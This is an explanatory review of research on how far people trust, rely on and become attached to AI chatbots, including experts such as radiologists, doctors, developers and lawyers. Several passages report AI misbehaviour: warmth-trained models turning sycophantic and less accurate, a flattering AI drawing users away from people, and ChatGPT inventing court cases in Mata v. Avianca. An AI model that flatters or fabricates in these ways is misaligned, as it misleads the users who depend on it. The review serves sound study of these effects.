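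The managers' reaction would make sense if they had less experience with AI. After one mistake, an 80% expectation that carries the weight of four past forecasts should fall to 64%, while one that carries the weight of ten should fall to 73%. To show that managers judge AI unfairly, researchers would have to measure how firm the managers' expectations of both kinds of forecast were.

### Days, months and years

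In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) followed 992 people who talked to a Google chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. Over five days, people's ratings of its competence rose by about 0.14 points per session, or a little over half a point in total. They also became more willing to follow its advice and felt closer to it. Competence ratings rose no faster for chatbots that remembered earlier conversations or knew the person's answers to a personal questionnaire than for the ordinary version.

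The participants had no correct answers to compare the advice with, and five days is hardly enough to find out whether advice about a strained friendship worked. Their growing trust may therefore have come from familiarity. They may also have learned to ask better questions, which would have made the chatbot more useful to them. The results exclude the roughly one in ten people who started but did not complete all five sessions, some of whom may have left because they thought less of the chatbot.

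Jones and colleagues saw no such rise among people without feedback in their second experiment. Their adviser argued about physics puzzles and disagreed with people half the time, which may make an adviser seem less competent than a supportive conversation about a friend does. In a Munich thesis on AI decision support, Zhang reports that people were especially likely to rely too much on an AI when decisions were hard and after they had used it repeatedly.

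*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), a three-wave survey, also found that people considered AI more reliable over time. Their growing confidence may have been justified if the AI tools they used improved between waves. Their views on data safety and on when using AI counts as cheating did not simply follow the same trend, so people can come to trust an AI's answers more without trusting it more in every respect.

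People can also keep relying on an AI when their trust in it doesn't grow. The ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) reports that people kept using conversational AI despite its errors because they felt it let them do more. The study questions an older theory, which it attributes to Bonnie Muir, that people's trust in a machine gradually grows as it succeeds and shrinks as it fails. A man who can't write French may have perfectly calibrated trust in a chatbot that makes a mistake in every letter it writes for him, and still use it because he couldn't write the letters at all without it.

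*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2025) covers the longest period of use. It reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some since its introduction. The experts could clearly point out the system's flaws, yet they had come to trust it over time.

Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system disrupted users' trust by making the system harder to understand and control. This response is sensible because each change makes the system's past behaviour a poorer guide to what it will do next. Even a real improvement should therefore leave users less sure of the system for a while.

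The experts also overrode some of the system's correct decisions because they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. For example, a planner who understands the system well might reject the most efficient schedule because it gives a driver too little rest, a factor the system leaves out. A researcher who only counted right and wrong answers would call this underreliance.

Interviews like these can't show whether the experts' trust matched the system's accuracy. They may also leave out people who stopped trusting the system and moved to other work.

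### From five chats to months of use

Short experiments can show how people respond to particular evidence, because researchers control what the AI gets right and what people learn about it. They are a poorer guide to what people will believe after months of use. Jones and colleagues note that hundreds of interactions over months or years could have very different effects from five short chats in one session. De Jong makes a similar point about research on AI-assisted decisions, most of which tests people only once.

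Some of the differences between the experiments and everyday use would probably help users. They can stop using a chatbot that keeps failing them, and they often have more reason to care about right answers than the participants in Jones and colleagues' study, who were not paid for them. The AI in that study also argued for wrong answers on purpose, and a chatbot that is wrong by accident may defend its answers less skilfully. Other differences make learning harder for everyday users. In the experiments with feedback, people immediately learned the correct answer from a source they had little reason to doubt, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

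A precise result from a short experiment can still be consistent with very different long-term outcomes. Suppose two women both start with a belief of 80% and a weight of ten, and use an AI that is right half the time. The first always moves half as far as an ideal learner would have moved by that point. The second compares each result with her own current belief and makes half the correction an ideal learner with that belief would make. She still expects too much of the AI, so its mistakes keep surprising her and lowering her belief.

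| Typical belief after | Ideal learner | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 answers | 65% | 72.5% | 71% |
| 100 answers | 53% | 66% | 59% |
| Very many answers | 50% | 65% | 50% |

The first woman will overestimate the AI by 15 points for as long as she uses it, while the second will eventually estimate its accuracy correctly. After ten answers, their estimates are still less than two points apart. The experiment that found learning at half the ideal rate had only ten questions per task, too few to show which woman most people resemble.

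## Does emotional attachment make people rely on AI more?

Emotional attachment seems to make people want to use an AI more, but experiments have not yet shown that it makes them follow more of its wrong answers. Attachment here means seeking closeness to an AI and being distressed to lose it. People can become attached to ordinary chatbots as well as to apps sold as companions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that a third of 2,028 UK adults surveyed had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT.

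### Liking, attachment, need and belief

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot every evening about his divorce. He may like talking to it. He may be attached enough to it that he would feel sad if it disappeared. He may need its help to write to his lawyer. And he may believe it when it explains custody law.

A person can have any of these attitudes without the others. People need translation apps they feel nothing for, and someone can grieve for a chatbot he knows is bad at arithmetic. Only belief is a judgment about whether the AI is right.

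Questionnaires often measure emotional attachment and reliance together. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured "emotional dependence" with questions about both distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues' reliance scale covers both acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions.

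This research also uses "overreliance" in a different sense from the usual one, which is accepting an AI's wrong answers. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "emotional overreliance" to mean turning to an AI in a way that becomes compulsive, excludes other people or weakens the user's autonomy. A person could do this with a chatbot that never gave a wrong answer.

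### How attachment forms

Companion chatbots answer at any hour and respond to what the user has just said, and some can also refer back to earlier conversations. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) argues from Reddit posts that these features, together with a recognisable personality, make a relationship with an AI feel mutual. Some posters felt guilty towards a chatbot or obliged to it, although they knew it was artificial.

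Confiding in a chatbot may strengthen a user's bond with it, because a reply that seems caring makes the next worry easier to share. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics were more comfortable sharing personal information than people who discussed politics. The difference was about 4 points on a 100-point scale after one week and 9 points by the fourth week.

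Memory may matter less than the Reddit posts suggest. In the same experiment, some people used a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. They clearly noticed this, but they liked the chatbot no better, and most other effects were too small to detect. A month may be too short for a shared history to matter much.

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 American users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI to try to work out the steps by which people become attached. Users who thought their companion was better able to think, plan and remember were more likely to feel as if they were with a friend. Those who felt this way engaged with the companion more, and those who engaged more were more attached.

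Everyone answered these questions at the same time, so the survey can't show which step came first. When the researchers swapped the two middle steps, about half of the links were no longer statistically significant. This gives some support to their original order, but the other links fitted either order.

Hwang and colleagues then had 110 of these users talk once a week to a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. After the first session, the users rated their attachment to it about 0.3 points lower than to their own companion, on a seven-point scale. The difference grew to 0.8 points in the second week, then shrank to 0.2 by the fourth.

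The participants already had AI companions, and their feelings about those strongly predicted how they felt about the new chatbot, so the bond may not have formed in just four conversations. By the fourth week, 26 of the 110 had also dropped out. If those who left cared least for the chatbot, average attachment would have risen even if nobody's feelings had changed.

### Three routes to more mistakes

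Attachment could affect how many of an AI's mistakes a person acts on in several ways:

mistakes acted on = questions asked × share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers followed

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot 40 questions a month. It gets 10% of them wrong, and she follows half of the wrong answers, so she acts on two mistakes. If she grows attached to it and asks 60 questions, she will act on three mistakes at the same rates. But she will get 54 right answers instead of 36, and may be better off, depending on whom she would otherwise have asked.

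If she still asks 40 questions but now follows 75% of the wrong answers, she also acts on three mistakes, but this time she doesn't get any more right answers. She might check less because she feels safe with the chatbot, or she might notice a reason for doubt and ignore it, as people sometimes do when a close friend's story doesn't make sense.

Finally, a chatbot that a user grows fond of may be wrong more often than one she finds dull. She would then act on more mistakes, even without trusting each answer more than before.

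Attachment could also make people more careful. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day has more chances to notice its mistakes, and may learn which subjects it handles badly.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

In Kirk and colleagues' main experiment, 2,028 people talked to a version of Meta's Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the model more or less "relationship-seeking" by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal calculations. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about themselves, while the coldest were formal and distant. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or UK politics.

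The table shows the average differences on scales from 0 to 100.

| What people reported | Relationship-seeking compared with relationship-avoiding AI | Emotional compared with political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the AI | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Finding it helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort in sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |

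People who talked to relationship-seeking versions were also 6 points sadder when the conversations ended. This sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, the novelty wore off, and the relationship-seeking versions' lead over the others in how engaging they were fell from 11 points to 4.

Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting an AI more while liking it less, and found the pattern in 23% of participants. About 68% of people came to want the AI more and 41% came to like it less, so 28% would have shown both changes if the two were unrelated. The lower observed figure means that wanting and liking tended to go together. The comparison between versions is better evidence that wanting can rise while liking falls, because the relationship-seeking AI produced about one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people.

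The effect on reliance was small and based on self-reports. Nobody checked whether the AI's advice was right or whether people had verified it. The relationship-seeking style may also have increased both attachment and reliance without one causing the other.

Topic affected reliance more than style did. But a conversation about one's own marriage offers more advice to act on than a debate about tax policy, so people would probably report relying on it more even if they trusted both equally. Still, people relied more on the emotional conversations while finding them less helpful, so usefulness alone does not explain their reliance.

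People became most attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions of Llama, while the most intense versions put them off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to the level at which attachment peaked.

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran a trial of the same length with 981 people. They asked them to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

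People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. People who had used companion apps before, and those who trusted the chatbot more, were also more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led people to talk longer. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so people may have come to trust the chatbot because they were fond of it.

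Most people were not very dependent. After the first week, the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

The trial also gives little support to the idea that a more human manner always creates more dependence. At the same daily use, people with the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed. But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer (6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text), so adjusting for time leaves out any dependence that the voice caused by keeping people talking.

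### Chat logs, interviews and Reddit posts

Chat logs let researchers study what people did with an AI companion without relying only on their memories. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 114 conversations donated by 110 adults from Replika and Character.AI, after removing pure role play. They looked for 14 behaviours linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or leaving important judgments to the AI.

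At least one of these behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%). But a single message was enough for a conversation to count, and some conversations had thousands of messages. Among all users' messages, 9.8% contained such a behaviour. The researchers saw signs of harm in 12 conversations, so at least 60 of the 72 showed no such signs.

The logs may not show all the harm, because they include only what users told the chatbot. A man who stopped seeing his friends may never have mentioned it. The logs also don't show whether he withdrew because of the chatbot or turned to it because he was already alone. More than a third of the people originally surveyed did not donate their conversations, and they may have differed from those who did.

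Namvarpour and colleagues studied 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. The posts describe comfort, a place to explore one's identity and practice for difficult conversations, but also harm to schoolwork and trouble stopping. An AI model guessed from the text whether the writer was aged 13 to 17. Its guesses matched the researchers' labels 91% of the time, but nobody verified the writers' ages.

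Posts like these can't show how common such problems are. The researchers searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so they were bound to find many troubled users. Teenagers who chat with an AI briefly and without problems have little reason to write about it.

In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) interviewed 22 adults who had talked to a chatbot called Day for a month without knowing that it had a goal for each conversation. When Day kept pressing a subject, people took this as a sign that it had intentions, and one participant said, "It has a mind of its own." Learning about Day's instructions made some people feel more in control and disappointed others.

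People's accounts of an AI's influence on them are less reliable, because they often don't notice that influence. A user who says she would never act on her AI companion's medical advice may be right, but a researcher would need to see what she does when she falls ill to know.

### A warm manner without a bond

A friendly manner alone may not make people more likely to follow advice. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK whether an invented city should set money aside for the risks of a flood-barrier project, as experts had recommended. Participants made a decision, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again.

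The assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, used the same prepared arguments with everyone. It added praise and emojis for some people, and for some it explained its points through their job or hobby. A keen gardener, for example, might read about flood barriers in terms of drainage.

In every version, 38% to 44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. Warmth and personal explanations made no detectable difference to these decisions. Used alone, each made the assistant about 7 points less effective, on a 100-point scale, at lowering people's confidence in the experts.

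The researchers also asked about two kinds of trust. People who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to reject the budget. Emotional trust, or how comfortable people feel depending on the assistant, did not predict their decisions. This fits the idea that people follow advice because they believe it, regardless of how they feel about the adviser. But participants answered these questions after deciding, so those who sided with the assistant may have called it competent to justify their choice.

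The experiment is weak evidence about attachment because people don't form much of a bond in one short chat about flood barriers. It also can't show overreliance in the usual sense, because the budget question had no correct answer.

### Are warm models less accurate?

Users who are fond of a warm chatbot could receive worse answers if training a model to be warm makes it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth training has this effect on five models, including GPT-4o. They took real chatbot conversations, rewrote the AI's replies in a warmer style and trained the models on them.

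Training chatbots to be warmer raised their share of wrong answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points on questions about facts, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. People who are attached to a chatbot are probably more likely to tell it that they are sad, so they may get less reliable answers when they are least inclined to check them.

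To test whether the warmth or the retraining itself made the models perform worse, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. These versions performed about as well as the original models or better.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree about the cause. They used almost ten times as many conversations and trained some versions on the original replies, with the tone unchanged. The table averages scores on three tests, which covered trivia, common misconceptions and medical exam questions.

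| Model | Before training | After training on unchanged replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67% | 62% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 54% | 58% |

Most of the loss occurred even when the replies were not made warmer. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

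That doesn't explain why the cold versions in the earlier study stayed accurate, since they were also trained on casual conversations. Perhaps a direct, concise style made up for the damage by helping the models answer factual questions. The unchanged replies may also have been worse than the models' own.

Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth can still do harm. They trained the same models on material closer to the tests, using either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each task. With the warm tone, Llama did as well as before on trivia and misconceptions. But on a test of whether a model contradicts its earlier answers under pressure, the warm versions of all three models scored 7 to 29 points lower than the varied-tone versions. Constant warmth may therefore make a model give in too easily even when it doesn't reduce what the model knows.

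Developers can probably avoid much of this. When Shi and colleagues told a small version of GPT-4o to be warm in every reply, its trivia score fell from 73% to 62%. When they told it to be warm only on emotional subjects, it scored higher on trivia than with any other instruction they tried. Users therefore can't infer a chatbot's accuracy from how friendly it sounds.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

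Some people discovered how attached they were to GPT-4o when they lost access to it. OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after protests. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and people protested again under the hashtag #keep4o.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected reactions in Japanese and English to the first removal of GPT-4o. One Japanese user compared the old model to a friend and wrote, "I cried all morning." Others complained that the new model reasoned badly or contradicted itself.

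*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protests. About 27% expressed attachment, 13% described needing the model for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Posts that described such a need were about twice as likely as the others to express attachment (48% compared with 24%), but most posts that expressed attachment did not mention such a need.

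Many people were also angry at the company. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger collection of about 57,000 posts and found that 15% were about users' experiences with GPT-4o, and another 15% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. People can resent losing a product they pay for even if they aren't emotionally attached to it.

The protesters were a small minority. OpenAI said 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), though that figure excludes anyone who would have chosen it but didn't have a paid account.

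Users often called the newer models cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this complaint and did not find that the newer models lacked empathy. The paper compares the users' protests to grief. If the comparison is right, an equally kind replacement would not have satisfied these users, because they missed one particular model.

The protests are evidence of attachment, since they show distress at a loss, but they don't show that these users believed GPT-4o too readily. Their attachment could still have affected the answers they got. Critics had called one version of GPT-4o too agreeable. A user who rejects a more accurate model because she misses the old one will get more wrong answers, however carefully she checks them.

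### Which comes first?

Fang and colleagues found a link between use and dependence, which could arise in several ways. Heavy use may lead to attachment or result from it, or loneliness may cause both. Good advice could also create a bond, as it sometimes does between a patient and a doctor.

Some evidence suggests that use comes before attachment. In research by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to the AI for a month had about twice the odds of choosing to say goodbye to it as people who had talked to it once. The researchers did not randomly assign people to these two groups, though both came from the same pool of participants.

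*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) describes how people could become emotionally dependent on AI without looking for a companion. A person uses a chatbot for everyday matters, finds it more comforting than she expected, and turns to it the next time she is upset. The paper points to evidence that a month of routine conversation shifted people's preferences towards AI support.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the best evidence for the other direction, a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or with none. People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the flattering AI reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one.

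Feeling understood by the AI statistically accounted for 59% of this change, while feeling surer of themselves did not explain why people wanted to return. The researchers could not randomly assign people to feel understood, so something else about the flattering AI may have caused the change. The experiment also measured only where people wanted to go for advice, not whether they followed it.

Researchers could test whether attachment makes people follow wrong answers by randomly assigning them to talk to a warm or a distant AI for several weeks. Each group's AI would then give the same advice, some of it wrong, in the same neutral wording. If the warm group followed more of the wrong advice but no more of the right advice, the relationship would have weakened their judgment. If they followed more of both, it would only have made them more willing to take advice.

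### Comfort and its limits

A lonely person who talks to a chatbot because it cheers him up isn't misjudging its accuracy, since it can comfort him even when what it says isn't especially wise. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit AI companions with easing their loneliness or even helping them through suicidal thoughts.

It is less clear whether the comfort lasts. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people were slightly less lonely on average after four weeks, but the trial had no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, so the change may have had nothing to do with the AI. Kirk and colleagues found that, immediately after a conversation, relationship-seeking AI improved people's mood more than distant AI did. This advantage shrank over the month, and neither emotional nor social health was detectably better at the end.

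People who spent the month discussing emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. They were no worse off than people who had talked to the AI only once, so the conversations probably did them little harm. But the conversations may have taken up time they could have spent on something more beneficial.

We can learn little about the most vulnerable users from these averages. In one lawsuit, the mother of a 14-year-old boy alleges that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from other activities before dying by suicide. A trial of the general population could easily miss a danger that affects very few people. However, a single case can't show how often such harm occurs or what would have happened without the chatbot.

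How much most users should rely on an AI depends on what they want from it. A man going through a divorce can tell whether evening conversations with a chatbot make him feel better, but he can't use that feeling to judge whether the chatbot is right about custody law. Finding it comforting is no reason to skip asking his lawyer.

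## Are experts and people who understand AI harder to mislead?

In their own field, experts are usually harder to mislead than beginners, but wrong AI advice still misleads many of them. It is less clear whether understanding AI helps, because the main trial of doctors trained in AI included no untrained doctors for comparison.

Knowing the subject, knowing how AI behaves, and being aware of one's own reasoning could each help protect someone from being misled. Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot how a client could pay less tax, and it suggests several ways of using the client's pension. Because she knows tax, she recognizes that one of them relies on an allowance that no longer exists. She also knows that chatbots sometimes describe outdated rules, which gives her a reason to check but doesn't show her which suggestion is wrong. Awareness of her own reasoning might help her notice that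 she is considering only pensions because the chatbot brought them up.

In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) argues that rejecting a bad suggestion and noticing that one's view of a problem has shifted are separate skills. Experts may have the first without the second. In one experiment Requarth describes, researchers showed homes with manipulated listing prices to estate agents and students. The prices swayed both groups about equally, but the students admitted it and the agents largely denied it.

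### Radiologists and wrong ratings

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale that guides doctors' next steps. Each came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Number of radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
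|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They were better than the others at telling which of the AI's suggestions to reject. They weren't just more suspicious of the AI, since they did as well as the others when it was right.

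At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would get about 62% of the last 40 mammograms right and the very experienced ones about 71%. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so the inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying every suggestion, even though following the AI led to their mistakes on the 12 it got wrong.

The experiment doesn't show how much the wrong suggestions lowered accuracy, because nobody rated the mammograms without the AI. Some of the gap between the last two columns is there because correct suggestions raised accuracy. Sánchez (2026) adds in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the AI was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

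In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with an AI's help and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers gave the all-clear in 63% of readings without the AI but only 23% with it. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so it is far from certain that very experienced readers are immune to the AI's errors.

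Experts may find an AI's omissions harder to notice than its false alarms, because an omission gives them nothing to check. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

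In real screening, mistakes are rarer and help is more common. Sánchez also reports a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. They correctly cleared the same share of healthy women either way. A radiologist who ignored such a system to avoid being misled would probably miss more cancers.

### Doctors trained in AI

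The 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

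The doctors given the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right 76% of the time, compared with 91%. Only half of the recommendations contained errors, so if the doctors did as well as the others on the remaining cases, their scores on the cases with errors would be about 28 points lower on average. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

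Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors in this trial immune to being misled, but it may still have helped. As Sánchez points out, untrained doctors might have done even worse.

Training may have limited effect because people can know that an AI makes mistakes without being able to spot them. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a reliability rating for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three different LLMs. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the other half. Both groups had AI training, so the extra information must have helped in a way that training had not.

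The doctors' mistakes may also have little to do with AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A course on how LLMs work would not help much with a general tendency to accept plausible advice.

Doctors may be more independent with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which a chatbot supported specialists' consultations. The researchers could not reliably tell which notes came from specialists who had the chatbot, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between specialists with and without it. This is evidence that the specialists did not simply copy the chatbot, but comparing overall patterns could miss a few cases in which it changed a doctor's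 mind.

### When experts reject good advice

Expertise can also lead people to trust an AI too little. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

This may help explain a surprising result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who had only the usual resources, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. According to Sánchez, the researchers proposed that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or asked GPT-4 poor questions, but did not test either explanation.

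Whether an expert should overrule an AI depends on which of them is more often right. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and an AI is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, then when they disagree:

chance the doctor is right = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

She should keep her own answer unless she has a specific reason to change it. If a new version of the AI is right 95% of the time, her chance of being right when they disagree falls to 32%, and she should usually switch. Her habit of overruling the AI, which worked well with the old version, would now make her diagnoses worse.

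The calculation assumes she knows nothing more about the case than the AI does. Experts often know more, as did the logistics planners who overrode an efficient schedule to protect their colleagues' well-being.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programmers soon find out whether their code runs, but they can still misjudge how much AI helps them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's trial with 16 developers, who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers completed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models.

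The table converts the results into minutes, for a task that would take 100 minutes without AI.

| | Time with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economics experts | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 minutes |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes |

The study had so few developers that the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. Even if it was only 2%, the developers were too optimistic by 22 percentage points, because they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Knowledge of AI did not help the machine learning experts make a better forecast. However, they had only a description of the projects, while the developers knew them well.

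The developers had just done the work, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Perhaps they also mistook less effort for less time.

The slowdown has probably ended. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for ten developers from the first trial and 4% for 47 new ones, though neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year earlier.

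People may still misjudge the size of the benefit. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast, but their median estimates of how much more value they produced were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question. These estimates can both be true, since a researcher might use AI to build a chart in an hour instead of a day, but the chart may not matter much to her project.

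METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported a gain in value of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They may have allowed for a bias they knew about from the first trial, which would suggest that being aware of one's own reasoning can help. But they may also have overcorrected, or done work that AI helped with less. The survey didn't measure anyone's actual output, so it can't show whose estimates were most accurate.

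### Invented court cases

Lawyers know how to look up a case, yet some have cited cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief because their subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. The brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

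The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases by November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

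These cases show that some lawyers rely on AI without checking it, but not how often. To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many court filings people prepared with AI, including those with no mistakes, and how many invented citations nobody noticed. The database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and its coverage is best in the United States, where court records are easier to search.

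The count can't show whether legal training protects people either, because it doesn't include how many filings each group made with AI. Suppose courts caught 800 lawyers and 1,400 people representing themselves. If the lawyers had made 80,000 filings with AI and the self-represented people 140,000, both groups would have been caught at a rate of 1%, and training would seem to make no difference. If the self-represented people had made only 14,000, their rate would be 10%, and lawyers would seem much more careful. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) gives a similar warning about his own collection, in which 64% of entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers.

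The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". If the models improved, lawyers may be receiving fewer invented cases without checking AI answers any more carefully than before.

### When expertise protects

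An expert who forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's can compare the two. This should help her notice disagreements, but there is little direct evidence that it protects her from wrong advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested both orders with 70 doctors in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Some doctors saw the analysis of a specially instructed version of GPT-4 first, while others gave their own diagnosis first. The AI then compared its reasoning with theirs.

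Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they judged first, compared with 75% with conventional resources alone. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher. The AI was very accurate, so its influence usually helped. A trial with more wrong advice might favour doctors who judge first. Even with this AI, consulting it after giving their own answers lowered doctors' scores for diagnoses and next steps in 12 cases and raised them in 52.

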